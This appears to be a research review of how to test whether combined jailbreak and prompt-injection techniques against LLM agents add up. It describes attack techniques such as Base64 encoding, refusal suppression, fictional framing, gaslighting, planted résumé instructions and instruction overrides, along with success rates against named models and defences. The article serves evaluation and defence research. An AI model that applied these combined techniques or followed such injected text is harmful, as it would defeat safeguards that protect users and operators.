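# Composition tests for attacks on LLM agents: do combined attack techniques add up?

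## What it means to combine attacks on an LLM agent

A composition test runs two or more attack techniques together against an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools, and compares the result with what each technique achieves alone. The separate results do not determine the combined result, so testers have to run the techniques together. If two techniques each work on 20% of a set of test tasks, together they might work on 40%, still on 20% because both succeed on the same easy tasks, on nearly all of them, or on almost none because one technique garbles the other.

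### The agent and its defences

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as essentially a language model in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, such as a request to open a file, send an email or run a command. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the call and adds the output to the conversation, and the loop repeats. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also includes memory that lasts across sessions, multi-step plans, and messages to and from other agents. A plain chatbot takes one input and returns one output, so a filter on each can check all of its text, but an agent's run can contain text from the user, web pages, emails and other agents, any of which can steer what happens next.

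That gives an attacker two broad options. In a jailbreak, the attacker words a request so that the model does an unsafe task it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants text in the material the model works on, so that it does the attacker's task instead of the user's. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hiring tool. An applicant adds a sentence to a résumé, perhaps in white text on a white page, and the model reports that the applicant is qualified. When the target is an agent, the damage can go beyond a wrong answer. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists a leaked record, a deleted row and a transfer of money.

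Developers place defences at several points along this loop, starting with the model's training. They use human preferences and feedback from other models to fine-tune the model to refuse certain requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why this fails. First, training also rewards the model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly, and a prompt can make those aims conflict with refusal ("competing objectives"). Second, safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual format without having been trained to refuse it in that format ("mismatched generalization").

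Input and output classifiers are separate models that check the prompt on its way in and the answer on its way out. Wei and colleagues also pointed out that a classifier cannot flag an encoded request it cannot decode. An activation probe is a small classifier that works on the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt, instead of on the text. In its September 2026 account of preparing its Astra model for release, OpenAI describes adding activation classifiers to the safeguards around GPT-5.6, on top of trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection.

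A monitor checks a run as it happens, including the agent's actions, and flags or blocks what looks harmful. The operator has to set a threshold because stopping or reviewing legitimate work costs money and frustrates people. Pramod and colleagues therefore judge monitors by how much misuse they catch at a set rate of false alarms. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that monitors for Astra would evaluate the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) across all agentic uses and trigger a security response to high-risk activity.

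Tool-call rules sit in the harness, outside the model. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, call the harness the natural enforcement point because every action the model proposes passes through it before taking effect. A rule might let the agent read a calendar but forbid it to send mail outside the company, and ordinary code can enforce that without judging what the text means. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) prefers such rules to detectors because even a thoroughly compromised model cannot send a secret down a network path that the system does not provide. A deployed agent may have several of these defences, and each one that an attack must pass in turn counts as a layer.

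### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test tasks on which the attacker achieves the goal. The rate means little unless we know how success was scored and how many attempts the attacker had. Wei and colleagues labelled answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer to the harmful question as a success, whether or not it was accurate. Liu and colleagues scored how well the model performed the injected task, so an attack that took over the model completely would still get a mediocre score if the model was bad at that task.

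The number of attempts matters even more. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where injection succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate would be about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The reported rates are lower, so the attempts are not independent, presumably because some targets are easier to attack than others. If a tester allowed a pair of techniques ten attempts but each technique alone only one, the extra attempts could by themselves produce a large apparent "combination effect".

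An attack's success rate also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the developer's published account of its tests), an attack in a constrained coding environment failed on all 200 attempts. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards. Later models have much lower rates on some tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen for Opus 5, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But those figures come from one benchmark. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment with an adaptive attacker, 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, or 2.09% with safeguards.

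A low attack success rate can also mean that the defence has broken the agent. *APEX* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions at the point of execution, tested an earlier defence called ClawGuard. On one suite, 6.48% of attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed only 6.48% of its proper tasks.

Test results also depend on whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive. A fixed attack set is written before the test, often before the defence exists. AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, supplies one. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and revises the attack until it succeeds or the budget runs out. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often. In an experiment recounted by Narisetty and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90%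 of the time against most of them.

Adapting does not always help the attacker. Narisetty and colleagues tested a hand-made adaptive attack against Progent, a system of tool-call rules, with a small open-weight model as the agent. The rules cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack reached only 2.6%. They describe the result as one small data point from a weak model and a single attack template, and they did not test stronger optimised attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of layered jailbreak defences, uses an adversary who knows the defence, and it reports the one defence for which the budget did not allow this. The argument for including composition tests in adaptive evaluation begins with the fact that an attacker who can adapt can also combine techniques.

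### Three things called composition

Researchers use "composition" and related terms for at least three kinds of attack, and a result about one kind may not hold for the others.

Stacking applies several techniques to a single request. Wei and colleagues illustrate their techniques with a mild question about what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. One technique tells the model to start its reply with a cheerful phrase of assent. Another writes the question in Base64, a standard way to encode data as plain characters. A stack applies both techniques to the same question.

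A multi-route attack pursues the same goal through several of an agent's inputs. Suppose the hiring tool is an agent that also looks up the applicant's website. The applicant can plant a sentence in the résumé, on the website, or in both. Two copies might work better than one because a filter could stop one and miss the other, but they might work worse if the repetition makes a monitor more likely to flag the attack.

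In a harmful sequence, the attacker arranges ordinary actions so that the whole does damage. Zhang and colleagues describe a maintenance task in which an agent reads a value from a local file and enters it in a public internet record. Both steps are routine. The value turns out to be the server's password, and an outsider can now read it. Permission to read a value, they note, is not permission to transmit it. When a user does something similar by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, the name is a decomposition attack, and Pramod and colleagues define it formally: the requests together accomplish the harmful goal, and no single one does. (The vocabulary is a mess. Chu uses "emergent" for harm that arises from a combination of authorised actions, and keeps "compositional" for attacks that get round a defence at one component by going through another.)

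In stacking and in multi-route attacks, each part is an attack with its own success rate, so "additive" means that the combined gain over the baseline equals the sum of the separate gains. In a harmful sequence, each step alone achieves the attacker's goal 0% of the time by definition. Any success by the full sequence therefore exceeds the sum, which makes the comparison uninformative.

A useful test of a harmful sequence needs some other reference point. One option is to give the agent the same harmful task in one piece, which shows how much splitting it helped the attack. Another is to compare a defence that judges each step separately with one that judges the whole run. In that comparison, "additive" would describe the defence, and would mean that the separate verdicts together catch as much as a single verdict on the whole run. They can catch far less. *APEX* reports that Progent, which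 checks tool calls one at a time, left the attack success rate at 100% on one suite of such attacks. The paper's own defence reduced the rate to 0% on all three suites when tested on their original attacks.

Some attacks are hard to classify. Payload splitting, which Wei and colleagues tested, breaks sensitive words into harmless fragments within one prompt. It is reasonable to count it as a technique that can be combined with others, because it is a single request with a measurable success rate (34% on GPT-4 for an automated version).

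### Combined attacks in 2023

Researchers were combining attacks on language models before most LLM agents existed. In July 2023, Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods, including single techniques and combinations, on 32 harmful prompts. The results are dated because the models, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, are long obsolete, but the design has most of what a composition test needs. It uses the same prompts and scorer throughout, and it measures a baseline and the component techniques separately.

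| What Wei and colleagues applied | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the plain request) | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection (a prescribed opening) | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression (rules against the usual refusal phrases) | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 encoding | 34% | 38% |
| These three together | 56% | 66% |
| The three plus a style constraint | 69% | 84% |
| All of these plus website content and format constraints | 94% | 81% |

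Every combination beats each of its listed parts, and Wei and colleagues concluded that combinations of simple attacks may be the hardest to defend against. On GPT-4, the three techniques separately gained 6, 7 and 10 prompts over the baseline, but combined they gained 17, less than the sum of 23. On Claude v1.3, they separately gained 0, 5 and 12, and combined they gained 21, more than the sum of 17. The technique that gained nothing alone on Claude may have contributed to the combination. With 32 prompts, these gaps of six and four are weak evidence that combining the techniques yields either less or more than the sum of their separate gains.

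Adding techniques did not always raise the success rate. On Claude v1.3, the combined attack succeeded on one fewer prompt after the last technique was added. The combined attacks did not work on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Wei and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to understand such complicated input. They also report a 100% success rate on both larger models for an "adaptive attack", a name that is now misleading. They counted a success if any of 28 attacks worked on a prompt, so the figure describes 28 separate tries rather than a new combination. Later work has followed up their account of mismatched generalization. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together by moving the request further from anything in its safety training.

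Liu and colleagues did the equivalent for prompt injection in a paper first posted in October 2023. They started with a naive attack, which appends the attacker's instruction to the data, and tried three additions: special characters, text telling the model to ignore its task, and a fake answer suggesting that the task was already complete. On GPT-4, the naive attack scored an average of 0.62 over 49 pairings of user task and injected task. The three additions scored 0.66, 0.65 and 0.70 when used separately, and 0.75 when used together.

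That is a gain of 0.13 over the naive attack, slightly less than the 0.15 that the separate gains add up to. An additive result would have needed a score of 0.77, but GPT-4 averaged only about 0.76 on the injected tasks when the researchers gave it those tasks directly, with no attack. The combined attack could hardly have scored higher, so we can infer very little from its shortfall about how the techniques interact.

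## How to tell whether two attacks add up

So far, "additive" has meant that the combined gain over the baseline equals the sum of the separate gains. Researchers also use other criteria, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same experiment.

Here, p0 is the success rate of the plain request, pA and pB are the rates with technique A or technique B alone, and pAB is the rate with both. The table assumes that A succeeds on 20% of tasks and B on 30%. It shows the rate that pAB must exceed to beat each yardstick, first when the plain request never succeeds and then when it succeeds 5% of the time.

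| Yardstick | How to calculate it | If p0 = 0 | If p0 = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best part | the larger of pA and pB | 30% | 30% |
| Independence | 1 − (1 − pA)(1 − pB)/(1 − p0) | 44% | 41% |
| Sum | pA + pB − p0 | 50% | 45% |
| Union | share of tasks that A or B breaks when tried separately | 30% to 50% | 30% to 50% |
| Log-odds | (odds with A × odds with B) / odds of the plain request, turned back into a rate | undefined | 67% |

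In the column with a 5% baseline, a combined rate of 43% is above the independence baseline but below the sum. A combined rate of 55% is above the sum but well below the rate expected under additivity in log-odds. An author could call either result synergy or interference, depending on which comparison they chose.

### What each yardstick measures

The easiest test to pass is whether a combined attack succeeds more often than its best part. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, call a pair of prompt rewrites "valid" if it succeeds more often than either rewrite alone, and they treat this as genuine synergy. *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs* (2025), which tests prompts built on one or two human cognitive biases, likewise describes pairs as synergistic when they outperform the individual effects. By this standard, a combined success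 rate of 31% in the example would count as synergy, even though the two techniques would reach 44% if they were unrelated and each worked as often as before. The test is still useful for choosing a prompt when only one can be sent.

The sum is the simplest way to express "more than the parts", but it can exceed 100%. For example, if two techniques succeed on 60% and 70% of tasks and the baseline is zero, the predicted success rate for the combination is 130%.

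The independence baseline avoids that problem. If A breaks a share a of the tasks that survive the plain request, B breaks a share b of them, and success with one is unrelated to success with the other, then (1 − a)(1 − b) of those tasks survive both. Across all tasks, the survival rate is (1 − p0)(1 − a) with A alone and (1 − p0)(1 − b) with B alone. The product of these rates contains the factor 1 − p0 twice, so the formula divides by it once. When p0 is zero, this is the Bliss model from drug research, which *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) traces to Bliss's 1939 work on insects and toxins. Under that model, two drugs that each block half of all infections would together block 75%.

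The choice between the sum and independence as a baseline changes how we should read the 2023 results of Wei and colleagues. Against GPT-4, their three techniques together succeeded on 18 of 32 prompts. The sum predicts 24, but independence predicts about 19 (with three techniques, the formula divides by 1 − p0 twice), so most of the apparent shortfall disappears. Against Claude v1.3, the combination succeeded on 21 prompts, more than either the sum (17) or independence (about 15) predicts.

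The odds of a 20% success rate are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Additivity in log-odds means that each technique multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whether or not the other technique is present. From a 5% baseline, A multiplies the odds by 4.75 and B by about 8.1, so together they bring the odds to about 2, which is a success rate of 67%. The log-odds scale suits yes-or-no outcomes because its predictions always stay below 100%. It also fits a plausible mechanism in which both techniques work against the same resistance, so two techniques that are too weak alone can succeed together.

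However, the prediction depends heavily on the baseline. If p0 is 1% instead of 5%, the prediction rises from 67% to 91%. On 100 tasks, those two baselines differ by four successes of the plain request. If p0 is zero, as it often is for a well-defended model, there is no prediction.

A tester has to count the union task by task, because the success rates alone don't determine it. The union is 30% if B breaks every task that A breaks, and 50% if A and B break entirely different tasks.

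The union matters most for deciding whether an evaluation needs composition tests. A tester who runs A and B separately already finds every task in the union, so the combination reveals new failures only if it breaks tasks that neither technique broke alone. The combined success rate can hide these tasks. If the union is 44% and the combination succeeds on 40%, the combination could still have broken ten of every hundred tasks tested that both separate attacks missed. A tester should count those tasks directly and rerun the separate attacks on them, in case the earlier failures were due to chance.

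### Either technique is enough, or both are needed

Two simple structures explain most of the ways in which a combined result can depart from the sum.

In the either-or structure, the combined attack succeeds on a task if A or B works on it. The combined rate is pA + pB minus the share of tasks on which both work, since the sum counts those tasks twice. If the overlap is what we would expect by chance, 6% in the example, the combined rate is 44%. Any overlap makes the combination subadditive, and without overlap the rate equals the sum. A rate above the sum therefore means that the combination doesn't have an either-or structure, provided that the comparison is fair.

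In the both-needed structure, an attack must get past two barriers, such as an input filter and the model's trained refusal. Suppose A gets past the filter on 80% of tasks but does nothing about refusal, and B overcomes refusal on 80% of tasks but does nothing about the filter. Alone, A always ends in a refusal and B never reaches the model, so both score 0%. Together, they succeed on 64% of tasks if passing one barrier is unrelated to passing the other. The best part's score, the sum, the independence baseline and the union are all zero here. A tester who discarded techniques that score zero alone would miss this combination.

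Overlap between the tasks where A works and the tasks where B works lowers the combined success rate when either technique is enough, and raises it when both are needed. The 64% in the example could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how much the tasks that pass one barrier overlap with those that pass the other.

Real barriers let some attacks through, which makes the both-needed structure harder to recognise. Suppose each barrier lets through 10% of attacks with no technique and 80% with the right one. The plain request then succeeds 1% of the time, each technique alone 8%, and the pair 64%. Adding the two gains to the plain rate predicts 15%, the independence baseline also predicts about 15%, and additivity in log-odds predicts 43%. The pair exceeds all three predictions, yet the techniques don't interact. Each raises the pass rate at its own barrier from 10% to 80% whether or not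 the other is present. Success rates multiply when an attack has to pass independent barriers, and pA × pB / p0 gives exactly 64%. So a result above the "independence baseline" does not show that the techniques influence each other, because that baseline assumes an either-or structure as well as independence.

*Antares-Smaug* (2026) gives a small example in which the parts of an attack combine differently in two versions of one model. The model chooses among named options, and the attacker adds a sentence to the text to steer the choice. In the released version, any sentence that names an option moves answers towards it, even if the sentence negates the option. In the fine-tuned version, the sentence must also contain an imperative or a claim. An imperative that names no option moves answers no more than an unrelated word does in either version. A composition result therefore applies to a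 particular pair of techniques and a particular target, and it may not hold after further training.

### The best configuration and the union

How far the union exceeds the best part has to be measured. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) measures this gap for two families of jailbreak and argues that papers should report distributional attack success. This includes the success rate of every configuration tested, the mean and best rates, and the union, which the paper calls Union Coverage. The paper also proposes a Variant Sensitivity Measure, which is the difference between the best and mean rates, divided by the best rate. A value of zero means that all configurations do equally well.

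One of the two families is PAIR, in which an attacking model revises a prompt over several rounds in response to the target's answers. PAIR comes with three templates for instructing the attacking model, and Maple and colleagues ran all three on 100 harmful prompts. After three rounds against the open model Mistral-7B, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of prompts, and at least one succeeded on 88%. Against the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the best template succeeded on 75% of prompts, and at least one succeeded on 93%.

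The other family, bijection learning, teaches the target a cipher through examples and then sends the request in that cipher. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the best of 36 settings succeeded on 17% of prompts, while the union of all 36 succeeded on 43%. The figures were 52% and 85% for Qwen3-0.6B, and 81% and 100% for Mistral-7B. The mean success rate across settings on Mistral-7B was only 16%, so the best rate is a poor guide to a typical one. Across both families, the union exceeded the best setting by 18 to 33 percentage points.

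Maple and colleagues conclude that the configurations are complementary, meaning that different ones break different prompts. The per-template success rates allow a rough check. After one round against Mistral-7B, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of prompts. If those successes had fallen on prompts at random, at least one template would have succeeded on 49% of prompts, and the actual share was 48%. After three rounds, the expected share was 93% and the actual share was 88%. The templates' successes therefore overlap slightly more than they would by chance.

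But the union counts three tries per prompt, while the best template's rate counts only one. If three runs of the 24% template were independent, at least one would succeed on 56% of prompts, which is more than the three different templates achieved together. Real reruns would succeed on fewer, because prompts that are hard on one run are also hard on the next. Without those reruns, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from using different templates and how much from having more tries.

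Errors by the judge, the program that scores the answers, also accumulate in a union. If a judge wrongly reports success 1% of the time, and its errors are independent, 36 tries produce at least one false success on about 30% of prompts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) warns about this effect and recommends validating the whole procedure, including the step that picks one response from many.

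The gap can also be small. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tests four wordings of an injection on agents, then picks the most effective one for each task. This improved on the best single wording by only 2.5%, presumably because the other wordings mostly succeeded on tasks where the best one already did.

Maple and colleagues ran every configuration separately, so none of this measures a combined attack. The union of their results is the baseline that a combination would have to beat.

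### What distorts the comparison

The most obvious distortion is a ceiling. If two techniques each succeed on 80% of tasks and the baseline is zero, their effects sum to 160%, so any combined result will look subadditive. Liu and colleagues' GPT-4 result had a similar problem because the model's own ability limited the score. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection in long documents, has a more extreme case, a paper-review task on which the naive injection, each embellished version and the combined attack all succeeded every time. That result is compatible with any relationship between the techniques. Testers can avoid a ceiling by using harder tasks, a stronger defence or fewer attempts.

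A higher success rate from extra attempts can also be mistaken for a combination effect. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent harmful requests to several models without any attack technique and varied the number of attempts. On Vicuna, an open model from 2023, the requests succeeded on 58% of goals within 5 attempts and on 98% within 80. Therefore, p0, pA, pB and pAB in the formulas above all have to be measured with the same number of attempts.

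Which component technique is strongest can also depend on the budget. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks at equal numbers of calls to the target model. Two of the attacks were TAP, which uses a second model to search a tree of rewritten prompts, and best-of-N, which repeatedly tries random changes to the text. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded more often than best-of-N after 5 calls (60.5% against 43.5%) but less often after 100 (91.5% against 96.0%). The paper counts calls to the attacking model separately, because two attacks can use the target equally and still differ greatly in how many of these calls they make.

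Papers about combinations do not always give the combination and its parts the same number of chances to succeed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a combination given 100 draws with a "sum of the parts" in which one part had a single draw. The mismatch can also favour the parts. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents, has one compound attack per case but up to three single-part attacks for each part. Counting only the best result for each part would give the parts extra chances.

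In other respects, that benchmark is well designed for a composition test. The task, the place of the injection and the harmful outcome stay fixed, and only the planted text changes. A single-part attack enters the comparison only if its reason would justify the harmful act by itself, and 466 of the 540 possible combinations of case and part have at least one such attack. This rule makes the parts comparable, but it leaves out reasons that are persuasive only when combined with others, which is where an effect that needs both parts would appear.

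Averaging over models before comparing attacks can also mislead. Luo and Han tested two attacks, Adaptive and DSN, whose success rates averaged 59% and 55% over six models. These similar averages hide large differences on individual models. On Llama 2, Adaptive succeeded on 2% of goals and DSN on 97%, while on Llama 3 the rates were 100% and 30%. An attacker who used the better attack for each model would average 76%. A combined attack that averaged 70% would therefore beat both averages but still do worse than choosing between the two. Testers should compare attacks on each model first and average afterwards.

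The techniques can also interfere with each other. If B rewrites the text after A has changed it, B may remove A's change, leaving a "combined" prompt that contains only B's. The success rate will then equal pB, and a tester might conclude that A adds nothing when the combination was never tested. Bugnot and colleagues check for this with a measure they call completeness, which records whether both changes are still present in the final prompt.

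Even when both changes survive, the model may no longer be able to do the task. An attack has to get past the defence and leave the model able to produce what the attacker wants. If a stack of techniques gets past refusal on 90% of tasks but leaves the model able to complete only half of those, its success rate is 45%. A single technique that got past refusal on 60% of tasks without impairing the model would do better.

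The scorer determines whether a tester notices that an added technique has ruined the model's answers. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back. A scorer that looked only for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of cases as successes, while a language model that judged whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request, because the model had misunderstood the task rather than refused it. With the first scorer, adding translation to another technique could look like a great success even if it ruined every answer.

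Testers can directly measure how much the combined techniques impair the model by applying them to harmless tasks. *Beyond Instruction Override* takes a related approach for agents by scoring the user's task separately from the attacker's goal. If both success rates fall when techniques are combined, the combination has probably confused the agent, and the lower attack success rate is not evidence that the defence worked.

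### Interaction models from statistics and drug research

The standard statistical method for separating joint effects from individual ones is a factorial experiment, which runs every combination of the factors. Two techniques therefore need four conditions: neither, A, B and both. The interaction is pAB − pA − pB + p0, the amount by which the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) describes the general version for yes-or-no outcomes, in which every effect is a contrast between proportions.

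Published interaction figures need careful reading because conventions differ. If the rates are 0% with neither attack, 20% with A alone, 30% with B alone and 60% with both, the excess over the sum is 10 points. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, also gives a convention that halves this to 5 points. A regression that codes absence and presence as −1 and +1 halves it again, to 2.5. Under the review's halving convention, the "main effect" of A is its average effect with and without B, which is 25 points here, although A alone gains only 20.

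Researchers have applied factorial methods to attacks on language models, but seldom to pairs of distinct attacks. The clearest example is *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026), which divided roleplay prompts into a persona, a scenario and a suffix of task instructions, and tested all eight combinations on four open models. The study also ran each combination on matched harmless requests to check whether the models still gave useful answers.

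Without the persona, adding the scenario to prompts that already had the suffix raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the suffix to prompts that already had the scenario raised it by 53.7. Each component had a larger effect with the other present than without it, so the pair was superadditive on average. Adding the persona to the suffix and scenario raised harmful compliance by another 12.4 points. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that a component with little effect alone can become influential once others are present.

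Two related papers use methods that would help in a composition test, though neither tests whether attacks add up. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) fits a log-odds model to four manipulative features of prompts. Its interaction terms show how each feature's effect changes with the objective in the system instructions, but the model has no terms for pairs of features. It does account for the correlation between results on the same test item, as a composition test should. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies the sum yardstick to the damage that stacked demands about format, persona and urgency do to coding performance. The same calculation would work for the loss of ability under stacked attacks. But the paper's "three-way interaction" is everything left over after subtracting the three separate effects, so it would also include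 any interaction between just two of the demands.

No preprint appears to apply Bliss's drug-combination model or its main rival, Loewe additivity, by name to attacks on language models, though work published elsewhere may do so. Borrowing these models would not settle which standard to use. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* criticizes the use of several very different definitions of synergy within drug research itself.

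Loewe additivity would be harder to apply to attacks. It treats two drugs as additive if some amount of one can replace an equivalent amount of the other, so it needs a dose for each. The number of attempts might serve as the dose, since the chance of at least one success can't fall as attempts are added. The number of copies of an injection would not work, because more copies can lower the success rate. In *Antares-Smaug*, going from one copy of the injected sentence to eight reduced success from 51% to 44% on the released model and from 30% to 18% on the fine-tuned one.

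## Every ordered pair of twelve prompt rewrites

The broadest pairwise test published so far appears to be by Bugnot and colleagues. They applied every ordered pair of twelve simple prompt rewrites to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public dataset, and sent the results to three chat models. The 132 ordered pairs produced 68,640 chained prompts per model. Depending on the model, only 5% to 14% of the pairs kept both rewrites intact and succeeded more often than either rewrite alone.

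The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, both first released in 2023, and DeepSeek's chat model. Bugnot and colleagues chose them because they refuse most plain harmful requests but don't block every weak technique. Nearly every pair might have scored zero against a stricter model, and we would have learned little about how the rewrites interact.

### The rewrites alone

Each rewrite is a call to a language model instructed to transform a prompt in one particular way. To make a pair, the researchers passed the first rewrite's output to the second. They did not search for good orderings or adjust a prompt after seeing the target's answer. An attack counted as a success only if one classifier labeled the answer unsafe and another classified it as doing what the original prompt asked.

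| Type of rewrite | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenario | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| Gaslighting (false claims about what is acceptable) | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Fallacious argument | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Claimed privileges | 12.9% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Assigned role | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Examples of compliance | 7.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
| Sentence for the model to complete | 6.7% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
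| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Encryption | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Paraphrase | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Override of earlier instructions | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Character obfuscation | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fiction is far ahead of everything else. The other eleven rewrites average 7.3% on DeepSeek, 9.8% on GPT-3.5 and 3.4% on GPT-4.

### Completeness

Bugnot and colleagues checked completeness, meaning whether both changes survive in the final prompt, using a set of language-model classifiers, each of which detects one type of rewrite. On 266 chained prompts that the researchers labelled by hand, the classifiers were right 91.67% of the time on average. Checking a pair takes two classifications, so if the errors are independent, both are right for only about 84% of prompts.

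Many pairs failed at this stage. When character obfuscation came first, most pairs had no complete prompts, presumably because the second model restored normal spelling as it rewrote the text. Encryption followed by paraphrase also tended to lose one of the changes. Rewrites that alter a prompt's argument survived much better than rewrites of its characters. Pairs that included gaslighting kept both changes in an average of about 420 of the 520 prompts.

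These failures reflect the method of combination more than the target's safety training, because the damage happens before the target sees the prompt. Someone who wanted both obfuscation and a fictional scenario could write the scenario first and then obfuscate it, or obfuscate only a few words.

This may also explain why the combinations that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023 all outperformed the individual techniques in them. They chose which techniques to combine, and these mostly occupy different places in a prompt, such as a prescribed opening and a list of rules about wording. Bugnot and colleagues passed the whole prompt through a second rewriter, which could overwrite any part of it.

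### Validity

Bugnot and colleagues counted a pair as valid if it worked better than either rewrite alone. They calculated each pair's success rate only from complete prompts, so that prompts in which one rewrite had disappeared could not make the pair valid. Some pairs had so few complete prompts that their rates were unstable. For each model, the researchers therefore discarded every pair with fewer complete prompts than the median, which was 134 on DeepSeek.

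This filter removes about half the pairs, regardless of their success rates. Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of all 132 pairs passed both tests, or roughly 7 to 18 pairs. Among only the pairs that remained eligible, the share is about 10% to 28%, which is higher but still a minority.

Attacks often failed even when both changes survived. Pairs that joined an instruction override with obfuscation, translation, encryption or paraphrase had an average of 338 prompts with both changes intact, but succeeded on only 0.76% of them. In other pairs, one rewrite weakened the other. Fiction was the strongest technique in the set, and pairs with fiction as the second rewrite consistently did worse than fiction alone. Pairs with fiction first generally did worse than fiction alone too. The pairs with fiction second could still be mistaken for synergy, because they often did much better than their first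 rewrite alone.

(The paper is not quite consistent here. Its discussion gives fiction followed by gaslighting as an example of synergy, which is hard to square with the finding that fiction did better by itself.)

The valid pairs also differed between models. Gaslighting, a fallacious argument or translation, when followed by examples of compliance, formed valid pairs on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4. No pair outperformed its parts on all three models. Bugnot and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on how each developer aligned its model.

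They may be right, but the lack of a shared pair is weak evidence for their claim. Each model has so few valid pairs that, if they were scattered at random, we would expect fewer than one to be valid on all three models. The valid pairs would also look randomly scattered if many of them had passed by luck.

Luck could play a large part in which pairs pass. A pair passes if it beats the better of its two rewrites by any margin, and Bugnot and colleagues give no confidence intervals or significance tests. On 134 prompts, an attack with a true success rate of 16% will usually score between 10% and 22%. A pair with the same true success rate as its better rewrite would therefore pass about half the time.

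The comparison also mixes two sets of prompts, since the pair's rate comes from its complete prompts and each part's rate comes from all 520. Suppose gaslighting succeeds on 16% of all prompts but on 22% of those where the pair is complete. If the pair succeeds on 20% of its complete prompts, it counts as valid even though gaslighting alone did better on the same prompts. The mismatch could also hide a useful pair. Recalculating each part's rate on the pair's complete prompts would fix this without new queries.

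### Superadditivity and the attacker's choice

A pair is valid if it succeeds more often than the better of its two rewrites does alone, which is the "best part" yardstick. On DeepSeek, gaslighting succeeds 16.3% of the time and a fallacious argument 14.4%, so a pair made from them is valid at any rate above 16.3%. If the plain request never succeeds, the independence baseline is about 28% and the sum is about 31%. A pair that succeeded 20% of the time would be valid but clearly subadditive.

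If neither rewrite does worse than the plain request, the sum can't be lower than the best part. Every superadditive pair is then also valid, but a valid pair need not be superadditive, so among the eligible pairs superadditivity is at most as common as validity and probably rarer. The two tests nearly coincide when one rewrite is very weak. Character obfuscation alone scored zero on GPT-4, so a pair that included it would beat the sum as soon as it beat the other rewrite's separate score.

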